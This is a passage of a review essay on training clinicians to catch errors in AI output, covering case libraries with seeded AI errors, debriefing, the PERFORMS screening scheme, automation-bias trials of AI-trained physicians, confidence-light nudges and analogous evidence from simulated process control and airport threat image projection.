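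Novak describes a slower method in the Harvard Macy Institute's *How Evidence-Based Medicine Can Provide Solutions for AI's Most Common Errors*. Learners in his online course fill in a table with each claim the AI makes, its source, the type of source and whether the source supports the claim. This works well for catching invented citations, but it would miss the omitted apixaban because the table lists only claims that the summary makes. To find an omission, learners have to start from the record and check whether each item appears in the summary.

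Learners then make a final decision, name any error they found and write the note they would leave in the record. After that, the teacher shows the reference answer and explains where the error came from. Learners who rejected a correct output need this explanation as much as those who accepted a wrong one. In *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, students who had used AI to write clinical cases said that without their teachers' corrections they might have absorbed its mistakes. The teachers also explained the reasoning behind each correction.

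The debriefing then covers how learners reached their decisions. The teacher can ask someone who caught the interaction what made them stop, and someone who missed it where they looked. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, explain why the moment of doubt deserves attention. Clinicians report "perking up" when something about a case feels wrong, but a confident AI answer may make the question seem settled before that happens. Clinicians also tend to consult a chatbot alone, with no colleague there to express doubt, as colleagues can in a group debriefing.

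*AI integration in healthcare simulation debriefing* points out that debriefings vary with the leader's skill, which is a good reason to write teaching notes for each case. Debriefings also take time. If each case needs five minutes of work and ten of discussion, a 90-minute session has room for six, which is enough for useful practice but far too few to score anyone's ability to detect errors.

### Courses that have used AI output

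The University of Virginia has run the exercise closest to a case library. A geneticist collected ChatGPT's answers to ten prompts, each of which described a patient who probably had a genetic disease and included four clinical questions (Worden, Cruise and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine*). In their first month, 155 medical students watched a video on how language models work. Each student then received one of the ten answers and had two weeks to write 300 to 500 words on its accuracy, clarity and completeness, citing four or five sources.

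Students then met in groups of nine with a genetic counsellor for 90 minutes. Three students in each group had the same answer, so they could compare their critiques before explaining the disease as if to the patient's family. A librarian later commented on the sources each student had cited.

The fixed answers let teachers prepare. Worden and colleagues note that the class would have produced more than 150 different outputs if students had written their own prompts. In the Harvard workshop, students could instead use any language model they liked. They practiced writing prompts, but their teachers could not know in advance whether errors would appear or what they would be.

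The Virginia exercise gives students more practice in appraising AI answers than in deciding whether to accept them. Students knew their task was to criticise, and the teachers included no answers known to be correct as controls. The teachers also never handed out correct answers, although later courses taught each disease. A student who missed an error could therefore have believed it for months, the risk that the biochemistry students described.

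In their essays, students generally found that ChatGPT gave a useful summary for a layperson but left out details that matter for diagnosis and management. Most comments on the course were positive, though some students called the discussion superficial or the essay unnecessary. One objected that ChatGPT was never trained as a medical assistant, so its poor answers proved little. That is a good reason to build cases from the tools learners will use on the wards. Worden and colleagues did not measure whether students got better at finding errors.

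Choy and colleagues did not either, although 168 students attended the Harvard session. Students rated their own knowledge and confidence higher afterwards, but 124 answered the survey before the session and only 62 answered the one after it. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not compare each student's answers before and after. They also did not quantitatively assess whether students could explain the risks of AI, which was one of the session's stated goals. Greater confidence would be unwelcome if students still missed the same errors.

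The London revision lecture came closer to practice in detecting errors, because students judged a mix of right and wrong answers and then got feedback. They responded anonymously through presentation software, so classmates could not see who had answered wrongly. But Waldock and colleagues did not test the students again on new answers.

Simulation centres can use errors that arise during the session itself. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, trainees practised handing over patients from the operating room to intensive care while an AI assistant produced a transcript and a structured note. Researchers counted 18 errors in five notes, including seven wrong statements and five omissions. One note recorded ephedrine when the team had said "phenylephrine", a different drug for raising blood pressure.

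The trainees said that the transcripts and notes helped them identify omissions and discuss the limits of AI. Debriefing about omissions requires the transcript or a recording, because the note alone doesn't show whether the team never mentioned the missing information or the AI dropped it. The remedy is better communication in the first case and better checking in the second.

Some errors show up when learners try to follow the AI's advice. A nursing educator interviewed for *Role reconstruction among double-qualified nursing educators in the generative AI era* has students ask an AI for a plan to move a stroke patient into a wheelchair, then practise it on a simulator. They find that stiff, spastic limbs make some steps impossible. The educator then explains what the plan left out and shows a video of the transfer being done with real patients. Physical practice suits procedures, but it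 would not reveal a drug interaction.

Another workshop, reported in *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, included about 25 minutes of evidence checking, in which students compared ChatGPT's output with two clinical reference tools, UpToDate and DynaMed. Like the Harvard workshop, it used live output, so students could get an answer with no errors.

### Proposals from imaging

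In a 2025 post on the American College of Radiology's website, Hodder, a fourth-year medical student, suggests that institutions curate libraries of AI misreadings to supplement residents' existing teaching files. Residents might review a set of head scans that the hospital's AI flagged for bleeding, decide whether they agree, and explain why. In another of her examples, the AI mistakes scarring from an old operation for pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and the patient's history and earlier films reveal the error.

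The post is a proposal and offers no data. A set made only from flagged scans would contain false alarms and correct alerts but none of the bleeds that the AI missed. To include those, teachers would have to add scans that the AI had passed as normal but that later proved abnormal. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* proposes reviewing cases in which the AI and expert readers disagreed. That would add some of the bleeds that the AI missed, but not those that the experts missed too.

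*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* (Hayes, 2026) proposes training radiographers, the staff who take the images, on images with injected faults and in a simulator where the teacher has misconfigured the AI in advance. Students would have to notice the problem, question the system's output, correct it and document what they did. Hayes wants teachers to mark the explanation and the student's level of trust as well as speed and accuracy.

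The proposal targets agentic systems, which carry out a chain of steps on their own. Such a system might choose a scanning protocol, adjust its settings and fill in part of a report before anyone looks. The radiographer then has no single output to accept or reject, and may have no natural moment to stop and check. Hayes argues that training should restore those moments.

One of his scenarios would easily become a training case. In it, a CT scanner automatically sets the parameters for a scan of the lung arteries, and the radiographer lowers the dose of contrast dye because the patient has impaired kidneys. A matched control would show the same settings for a patient with normal kidney function.

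Hayes cites studies in which virtual-reality simulation improved radiography students' clinical performance, but says researchers still need to test whether simulation reduces unexamined acceptance of AI. He also discloses that he founded and runs the company Virtual Medical Coaching.

### DEFT-AI and supervision on the ward

Much of a trainee's AI use happens with real patients, where nobody has prepared a reference answer. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a *New England Journal of Medicine* review (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), presents DEFT-AI, a framework for supervisors in that situation. The review warns that clinicians may lose skills they had ("deskilling"), that trainees may fail to acquire them ("never-skilling"), and that AI errors may reinforce bad practice ("mis-skilling"). It argues that supervisors must teach, assess and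 model critical thinking explicitly.

Hunton and colleagues count DEFT-AI among the early frameworks that encourage trainees to verify AI output and reflect on it. On the ward, however, the supervisor may not know whether the output is right either. Supervisors may be comfortable checking the AI on a straightforward problem but much less sure on an unfamiliar one, which is when a trainee is most likely to have asked for help. A panel has already settled the answer to each library case, so supervisors could use these cases to rehearse discussing AI output with trainees.

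Hunton and colleagues suggest asking trainees why they consulted AI for a problem and what they told it. Learners working on a library case did not write the prompt, so the debriefing could show it to them and ask what was missing. The original prompt for the warfarin case, for instance, omitted the patient's sex.

Feigerlova proposes "AI pause points" for ward rounds, which are short, regular stops when the team questions an AI output. These need little preparation, and a teacher could follow one with a library case on the same kind of AI failure. Feigerlova reports no results from using them.

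### PERFORMS as a model

PERFORMS, a long-running scheme in UK breast screening, solves many of the same practical problems. It regularly gives mammogram readers sets of difficult cases and compares their decisions with an expert panel's, but it does not test them on AI errors. The government's *guidance for breast screening mammographers* requires all mammogram readers to take part.

PERFORMS describes how screening centres send in difficult cases each year, and how expert radiologists judge their difficulty and suitability. Readers get graphical feedback as soon as they finish a set. Once everyone in the country has taken part, they also get anonymous data comparing them with their peers. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* adds that the organisers mark each cancer's position from the pathology report, and that an expert rechecked the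 marks on all 328 malignant lesions in 2023.

| Task | In PERFORMS | In a library of AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | Screening centres contribute anonymised mammograms | Departments contribute AI outputs, right and wrong, with the records behind them |
| Setting the answer | Expert panel and pathology reports | Expert panel and the passage or reference that exposes the error |
| Size of a set | 60 cases, twice a year | Fewer, because a long record takes more time than a mammogram |
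| Access | Organisers check eligibility before approving an account | The same |
| Setting | The reader's usual workstation | The screen on which the clinician normally sees the AI output |
| Feedback | Immediate comparison with the panel, later comparison with peers | The same, with separate catch and false-alarm rates |

PERFORMS has also used cases to address excessive suspicion. Its sets normally contain many cancers, but in October 2021 the organisers added an optional set to help readers recognise features that need no further investigation. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in an abstract in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, followed 317 readers who took this set and the regular sets before and after it. The share of cases they recalled for more tests fell from 37.1% to 34.5%, and the share of women they correctly returned to routine screening rose from 83.3% to 88.0%.

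Chen and colleagues conclude that targeted training can change a reader's performance. That may be right, but the abstract gives no figures for readers who skipped the optional set, and the later regular set may have contained easier normal cases. The abstract also gives no information on whether the readers found as many cancers as before. The idea is still worth borrowing for clinicians with a high false-alarm rate, who could take an extra set made up mostly of control cases that look suspicious.

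The abstract also cites earlier research in which PERFORMS results reflected how people read real mammograms. Hospitals would need similar evidence for a library of AI errors before using its scores to judge individual clinicians.

### Looking after the library

An AI error can go out of date when the software changes, unlike a biopsy-proven cancer diagnosis, so the library needs version numbers for both its cases and the AI systems behind them. If the panel shortens the antibiotic course in the warfarin case from five days to three, the case becomes version 2, and the organiser keeps its results separate from those for version 1. A new treatment guideline should prompt a review of every case that depends on the old one.

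Teaching cases and test cases have to be separate. Learners discuss teaching cases openly and will remember them, so a case used for teaching can never be used in a test afterward. The two cases in a matched pair should also both be used for teaching or both for testing, because otherwise a learner could practice on one and be tested on the other.

Answers will leak eventually, especially if several hospitals share the library. One sign is a catch rate that jumps on one case, say from 55% to 90% between two groups of trainees, and stays flat on the others. Another is that learners name the missing drug without opening the record. Checking who has an account, as PERFORMS does, reduces the risk. The organiser also needs spare cases that have already passed the panel, to replace leaked cases that are moved to teaching.

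Privacy rules apply to the AI's prompt and output as well as to the record. An output can repeat a name or date that someone has removed everywhere else. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* recommends using de-identified cases on platforms the institution has approved, because a commercial chatbot might keep whatever a teacher uploads. In a small hospital, staff may recognise a patient from an unusual story even without a name, so the writer may need to change the story or use a case from elsewhere.

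The organiser can list the cases by failure mode, specialty and patient group to find gaps in coverage. Each group needs both adversarial and control cases. If every older woman in the library has a faulty summary, learners may start to treat age and sex as signs of an AI error.

Failures that affect one patient group are the hardest to document, and an exercise from Novak's course could help find them. Learners run the same prompt in several AI systems and change details such as the patient's race, age or sex. A recommendation that changes without a clinical reason may indicate bias. But models also give different answers to identical prompts, so the organiser would have to run each version many times before using the result in a case.

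Retiring a case requires the same kind of repeated testing. If the current model answers the warfarin question correctly 20 times out of 20, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a model that fails 14% of the time has roughly a 5% chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row. After 100 correct answers in a row, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3%. Even a 3% error rate may be too high to justify retiring the case if the error could kill a patient.

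The decision to retire a case should also depend on the tools learners use. Hospital software may run on an older model, as the San Diego summary tool did, so a failure can persist there after it has disappeared from the newest models. Once the hospital software no longer produces the failure either, educators can archive the case. New cases can come from local audits and AI morbidity and mortality reviews.

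### Is it fair to hide the errors?

Showing learners a false AI output without telling them it is false seems deceptive. Learners may feel tricked and trust the teacher less. Some may also remember the false statement and forget the correction.

Simulation teachers face the same objection whenever a manikin's heart stops without warning. They usually answer it by agreeing the terms with participants beforehand. Participants know that the patient isn't real and that the teacher may have planned complications, and they agree to act as though the situation were genuine. A session on AI errors can work the same way. Learners agree to judge a set that contains wrong outputs, and the teacher conceals only which ones are wrong, because finding them is the task.

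This reply justifies surprise but not lying. If the teacher says a pharmacist has checked every output and then includes a dangerous one, learners have not agreed to that. Researchers sometimes need a stronger deception to find out how people behave when they suspect nothing. The radiologists in the mammography experiment, for example, believed the suggestions came from an AI system. Such studies need ethical approval and an explanation to participants afterwards. Ordinary teaching rarely needs such deception.

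Learners who are told that a case set contains errors may look harder for them than they would at work. Adding occasional test cases to ordinary work, with staff consent, can reduce this effect, because staff know that tests will come but not when. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags.

The agreement also obliges the teacher to correct every false statement. An online module should not let anyone finish a case without seeing the answer, and a learner who leaves a seminar early should get it by email. This is harder with tests, because a full explanation gives away a case that the organiser may want to reuse. As a compromise, the organiser can explain the failure and the safe response without releasing the case. If that would leave anyone believing something dangerous, the organiser should release the full explanation and replace the case.

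Learners also need to know how their scores will be used. One of the field's unanswered questions, according to *Radiology AI training and assessment*, is how to reassure radiologists that they won't be punished more harshly for errors they make while working with AI. A trainee who fears that failing to spot an AI omission will go on their record has good reason to reject every AI output, which defeats the purpose of the control cases. Practice results should therefore stay out of formal appraisals, and teachers should tell learners before a test if it will count.

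## Does teaching clinicians about AI protect them from its errors?

Most of the courses described so far were evaluated by asking learners for their opinions of the teaching, not by testing whether they caught more errors afterwards. A research group in Lahore came closer to testing this in a trial of physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians given AI advice with planted errors did worse than those whose advice had no planted errors, so the course did not fully protect them. The trial included no physicians who hadn't taken the course, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

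### Trained physicians and faulty advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues ran the trial from June to August 2025. They published it as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and then in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 participants came from several medical institutions in Pakistan and had taken a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the registry entry, lists a looser entry requirement of ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation.

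Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes in random order. They could use ordinary reference sources and could also open a recommendation from GPT-4o for each case. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. The researchers could not check whether they had achieved this aim, because the trial had no group of physicians who worked through the same cases without AI advice.

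Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. Another copy of the registry entry, on Syfrah (2025), gives the marking scheme.

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three leading diagnoses | 1 for each plausible diagnosis |
| Findings for and against each diagnosis | 1 for each correct response |
| Most likely diagnosis | 18 for the most accurate answer, 9 for a reasonable one |
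| Up to three next steps | 1 for each fully correct step, 0.5 for a partly correct one |

The most likely diagnosis is worth 18 points in this score, out of a maximum of 30 if a physician can earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings on each diagnosis. Under the plan registered in April 2025, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), that answer would have been worth at most 2 points out of 23, on the same assumption. Under the 18-point scheme, a physician who reasoned well but followed the AI to a wrong diagnosis lost most of the marks. The drop in scores would probably have been smaller under the April scheme.

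Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with seeded errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The first group named the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

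These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the six cases contained one. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians given faulty advice correctly diagnosed about 62% of the cases with a wrong recommendation, compared with 90.5% for the group given unaltered advice.

Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who saw the errors was probably larger still. Comparing the scores of physicians who opened the advice with those who didn't would not measure this effect reliably, because physicians may open the advice mainly when a case puzzles them, and they might score lower on those cases even without AI.

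The result also depends on three seeded errors. Other errors might have been much easier or harder to catch, and recruiting more physicians would not remove that uncertainty.

### Did the training fail?

The researchers assigned the faulty advice at random, so it probably caused the lower scores. This happened even though the physicians had learned to evaluate AI output, so a hospital shouldn't assume that staff who have completed a course like theirs will catch the AI's mistakes.

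Whether the course helped depends on how much untrained physicians would have lost on the same cases. The figures in the left-hand column are invented.

| Drop among untrained physicians | What the course would have done |
|---|---|
| 25 points | Prevented 11 points of the loss |
| 14 points | Nothing |
| 8 points | Added 6 points to the loss, perhaps by making physicians trust the tool more |

The trial's result is compatible with every row. Untrained clinicians in other experiments judged different cases containing different errors, so their results can't show which row applies.

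Some summaries of the trial overlook this. The newsletter AI-Rx says that AI literacy training "doesn't prevent automation bias" and that better education isn't the solution. The first claim is fair if it means training doesn't remove the bias completely. But it doesn't follow that education is the wrong remedy, since a course that halved the harm would be well worth having. AI-Rx recommends hiding the AI's advice until clinicians have recorded their own thinking, and requiring them to document any override of a high-risk recommendation. These may be good ideas, but the trial didn't test them.

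The newsletter also attributes the 14-point drop to AI exposure, although both groups had access to AI. Qazi (2026) makes a similar mistake in the talk abstract *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describing the comparison group as "unassisted physicians" although that group had GPT-4o's unaltered advice. The difference between the groups therefore combines the harm from being misled with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given.

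Losing that help could lower scores considerably. In an earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed up to six vignettes each. Those with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The later trial's 14-point drop across six cases would be about 28 points on the three faulty cases if the groups did equally well on the other three. Physicians might have lost about that much even if they spotted every error and relied on their own knowledge instead.

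This comparison is rough because the two trials had different participants and may have differed in their cases and marking. The wrong advice probably misled some of these physicians, since clinicians in other experiments have readily followed wrong advice. The trial would have needed a third group, with no AI advice, to show how many were misled.

In the earlier trial, all the physicians took the AI training, and the researchers then randomised them to have access to GPT-4o or not. The 27.5-point gain therefore measures how much access to GPT-4o helped trained physicians, although Qazi credits it to "a structured AI literacy intervention". Neither this trial nor the group's later one compared trained physicians with untrained ones, so neither can prove that AI training works or that it fails.

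The training in the earlier trial also lasted 20 hours and, according to CW Pakistan, taught physicians how to identify and respond to incorrect AI output. Even so, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. They evidently did not benefit from some of its correct answers, and may have rejected some of them. A course that made physicians more suspicious of AI might help them when its advice is faulty but lower their scores when it is sound.

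### Lectures, surveys and warnings

Learners have also struggled after shorter teaching. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise in which 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. The students did not reliably distinguish AI influence that helped them from influence that harmed them. Because the lecture was part of the exercise, this result does not show how much the lecture helped.

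Surveys can follow learners for longer, but they don't test whether learners catch AI errors. Ong and colleagues discuss a study of how learners' use of AI in diagnosis, AI literacy and critical thinking were related over time. It tested whether an earlier value of one predicted a later value of another, which is better than a single survey for working out which came first. However, the learners rated themselves, and a student who reports thinking critically about AI may still approve a summary that leaves out apixaban.

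Kıyak's trial, described earlier, found that warnings made little difference. This is weak evidence about the effect of courses, because a warning takes a few seconds to read and doesn't explain how to check the AI's output.

A course could plausibly help with some errors and not others. A clinician who has learned that chatbots misdescribe studies knows to open the cited paper, and one who has learned that AI summaries omit information knows to read the patient's record first. But in the Lahore trial, physicians had to recognise that a plausible diagnosis did not fit the patient, and knowing how language models work gives little help with that. A physician who lacked the medical knowledge could have suspected every recommendation without being able to identify the three that were wrong.

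### A traffic light beside the advice

Hospitals could also change what clinicians see on the screen. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They used a nudge, a small change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who each judged six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time both groups received the same faulty advice, and only one also received the nudge.

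The nudge appeared when a physician opened the panel containing the advice. At the top was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind the physician that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation came with a numerical rating and a coloured light. The registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the researchers planned to set the colour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light:

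- red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy
- orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A benefit at the lower end of that range would be trivial. The sample was also larger than the target of 50 physicians that the registry copy on Syfrah (2026) still listed in late March 2026. Adding recruits does no harm unless the researchers looked at the results before deciding to continue, which would make a chance finding more likely.

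The 7.6 points are an average over cases with wrong advice and cases with correct advice. The nudge might have raised scores by 15 points on the three cases with wrong advice and left the others unchanged, which would be a clear success. Or it might have raised scores by 25 points on the cases with wrong advice and lowered them by 10 on those with correct advice, because physicians became too suspicious. The second result could do more harm than good in a hospital where most advice is correct. The registered plan included comparing the nudge's effect across the colours of the light, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

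Every physician had taken AI training, so the trial tested the nudge only as a supplement to a course. Physicians saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so either might have caused most of the nudge's effect. The light is the more likely cause, because the accuracy figure was the same for every case and didn't indicate which advice was wrong.

The physicians could not use all of their training in the trial, because they read prepared recommendations instead of questioning ChatGPT themselves. This kept the advice identical for everyone. At work, a physician could ask the chatbot which findings don't fit its diagnosis, and skill in prompting might then help expose an error.

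Three other models had already done some of the checking, so a higher score with the light doesn't mean that physicians became better at finding errors. The test lasted a single session, so it can't show whether physicians stay alert after the light is removed.

### When the light is wrong

The rule for setting the colour can hide a useful disagreement between models. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 80%. If two models give a recommendation 100% confidence and the third gives it 45%, the average is about 82% and the light is orange. The third model's low score may be the only sign of an error. Orange also covers averages from 80% to just under 100%, so if the models seldom give 100%, most of the sound advice will get the same colour as this doubtful case.

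The researchers used several models so that one overconfident model would not decide the colour. That works less well if the models make the same mistakes, as they tended to in the comparison that Amoei and colleagues cite. GPT-5.1 also helped rate advice that it had generated. This may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 could flag statements it would not have generated. It is more likely to miss its own mistakes, so the light could be less reliable in a hospital than in the trial.

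Misplaced reassurance can lead clinicians to abandon their own good judgement. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a supporting citation had this effect when the advice was wrong, as described earlier. When the advice was correct, physicians whose own answer had differed adopted it 77% of the time with a supporting citation and 34% without one. Physicians were therefore more likely to follow advice with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have rated the source generously because the answer had already convinced them. A green light next to a wrong recommendation could still be just as persuasive.

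The format of AI advice can affect whether people follow it when it is wrong. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were more likely to follow incorrect advice when it came as a list of possible diagnoses than when it came as a single answer, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*.

In an invented example, clinicians without a warning light catch 40% of wrong recommendations. With one, they look harder at recommendations marked red and relax about the others, so they catch 70% of the wrong recommendations marked red and 20% of the rest. The light therefore has to mark more than 40% of the wrong recommendations red for clinicians to catch more errors with it than without it.

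| Wrong recommendations marked red, out of 100 | Caught with a red light | Caught without a red light | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| 40 | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| 20 | 14 | 16 | 30 |

A light that marks 40 of the errors doesn't help here, and one that marks 20 leaves clinicians worse off than no light at all. Red lights on correct advice would do further harm, because clinicians would spend time checking that advice and might reject some of it.

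Omissions are a particular problem for a light of this kind. Models that rate the summary of the man awaiting bowel surgery can't detect that apixaban is missing unless they also receive the forty-page record. Without it, they might correctly rate every statement as accurate, and the surgeon might take those ratings to mean that nothing is missing.

The risk grows when the signal also determines which cases a clinician sees. Syfrah lists a trial of SCOUT, a system that checks AI diagnoses of coronary heart disease for disagreement between models, inconsistent answers and weak reasoning, and refers the unreliable ones to clinicians. The trial is meant to test whether SCOUT can shorten review time without making diagnoses less accurate. If clinicians review only the cases it refers, nobody will catch the errors in diagnoses it rates as reliable.

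A hospital that installs a confidence light should therefore check how often the light stays orange or green when the local tool makes an error. Case writers can use errors that got a green light as adversarial cases and correct recommendations that got a red light as controls.

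## Does practice on faulty AI output improve clinical judgement?

Nobody seems to have directly tested the central claim for adversarial training cases, that practice on faulty AI output improves clinical judgement. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians or students to practise on cases with wrong AI output or to spend the same time on something else, then compare how well the two groups judged new cases. The existing evidence is indirect and comes mainly from simulated control rooms, airport security and a trial of CT training that involved no AI.

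The trials by Qazi and colleagues used faulty advice to test physicians, not to train them. Two other studies are more relevant because they examined the use of AI during training. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays: 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with the AI's score always on the screen. They made smaller errors with AI, and they resisted its score when it was badly wrong, for example by more than 2 points on an 18-point scale. All eight had seen examples of the AI's output beforehand, so the study can't show whether the examples helped.

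In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), one group that trained with AI support recognised 67.6% to 71.8% of cleft lips and palates across four exams, compared with 55.2% to 63.3% for a group with traditional training. But the exams measured how well people recognised clefts, and a trainee can get better at that without getting better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

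### Operators who had seen an aid fail

The closest experiment to a direct test used a simulated spacecraft. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to manage the cabin's air supply and analysed the results of 23. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and suggested a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings.

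All the students first spent four hours learning to find faults by hand. In a second session they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly throughout practice for half the students, but raised no alarm for two of the ten faults for the other half. Students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute block.

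The 100-minute test followed. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| Error in the test | Students who only heard a warning | Students who also met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to react in time to the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to react in time to the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
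| Acted on the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Both groups had the same warning, so the difference at the first missed fault comes from having experienced failures, with feedback, and not from being told about them. The difference is large but uncertain because the groups were small. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other.

The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed fault. The untrained students seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had learned from two in practice. Training could still be worth having, because the first failure may kill a patient, and clinicians can't count on learning from it. In the simulation, an undetected fault drove the cabin's readings far out of range, but a surgeon who operates without knowing about the apixaban may see heavy bleeding and never connect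 it with the AI summary.

The last row of the table matters most for case design because it shows that practice with missed faults did not make students any less likely to act on a false diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), in which the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not check more when it gave no diagnosis. Exposure to false diagnoses reduced the tendency to check too little, but may not have removed it.

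These experiments differ from hospital work in several ways. The students had no professional experience of the task, were tested immediately after practice, and could look up every fact they needed with a click. The aid's alarm and its diagnosis were also visibly separate functions, whereas an AI summary can invent one drug and omit another in the same paragraph. Clinicians might generalise more easily from one kind of error to another when both appear in the same text, but nobody has shown this.

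*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, reached the more pessimistic conclusion that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, in experts or in novices. This contradicts the earlier findings less than it seems to, because practice with an aid that works well differs from practice with its failures, and training can reduce a bias without preventing it. In the spacecraft experiment, 18% of the students with failure experience still missed the first fault. The review is still a good reason not to expect a course of adversarial cases to make clinicians reliable at catching AI errors.

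### Planted threats at the airport

Airports plant test images in security officers' everyday work, a practice called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the officer doesn't react within a set time, the machine displays a message that they missed a planted threat. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that messages also appear when an officer finds a planted threat or raises the alarm over a bag without one.

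The system is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect described earlier. It also gives officers regular feedback, which they would otherwise almost never get, and lets managers measure their performance. At many airports, officers whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

The planted images don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images from one European airport. They judged that 24% had a visible artefact, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these faults appeared in 34% of the images. Faults were much more common when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray (65% of images) than when it was in a bag (8%).

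The study did not measure whether planted images help officers find real weapons. Without that evidence, the fact that two-thirds of the images looked realistic does not establish the study's claim that the system still serves its purpose. Officers at this airport detected 88% of planted threats, but they may have caught some of them by noticing artefacts in the images. The study warns that officers could start to look for artefacts instead of weapons. Better evidence would be hard to collect because real threats are so rare.

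The comparison is even weaker for clinicians. Airport officers search images without any advice, so the planted threats give them practice at searching but not at doubting a machine's answer. Threat image projection does show that employers can run planted tests on a large scale during ordinary work, and that giveaways easily get into such tests. A computer places the threats at the airport, and a case writer who uses a language model to seed errors could introduce similar giveaways just as quickly.

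### Residents who made their own mistakes

The best-designed study in medicine concerns a related idea, error management training. Learners try hard problems before they are taught the solution, and teachers treat their mistakes as useful. *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation* (Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 212 emergency medicine residents from seven US training programmes. All of them received an hour of online teaching on nine head CT scans.

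All residents received the same teaching material, but the researchers varied what they did before reading it. Two groups looked through each scan and answered questions, which were difficult for one group (such as which type of bleeding the scan showed and where) and easy for the other (such as whether there was any bleeding). The control group read the explanation first and answered no questions. A one-hour test followed immediately and included familiar cases, which resembled the teaching scans, and novel cases, in which residents had to apply the same concepts to scans that looked different.

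| | Difficult questions | Easy questions | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers during training | 51.4% | 15.8% | None asked for |
| Score on familiar cases | 75.1% | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| Score on novel cases | 60.6% | 45.2% | 40.9% |
| Finished the final test | 45 of 70 | 48 of 71 | 57 of 71 |

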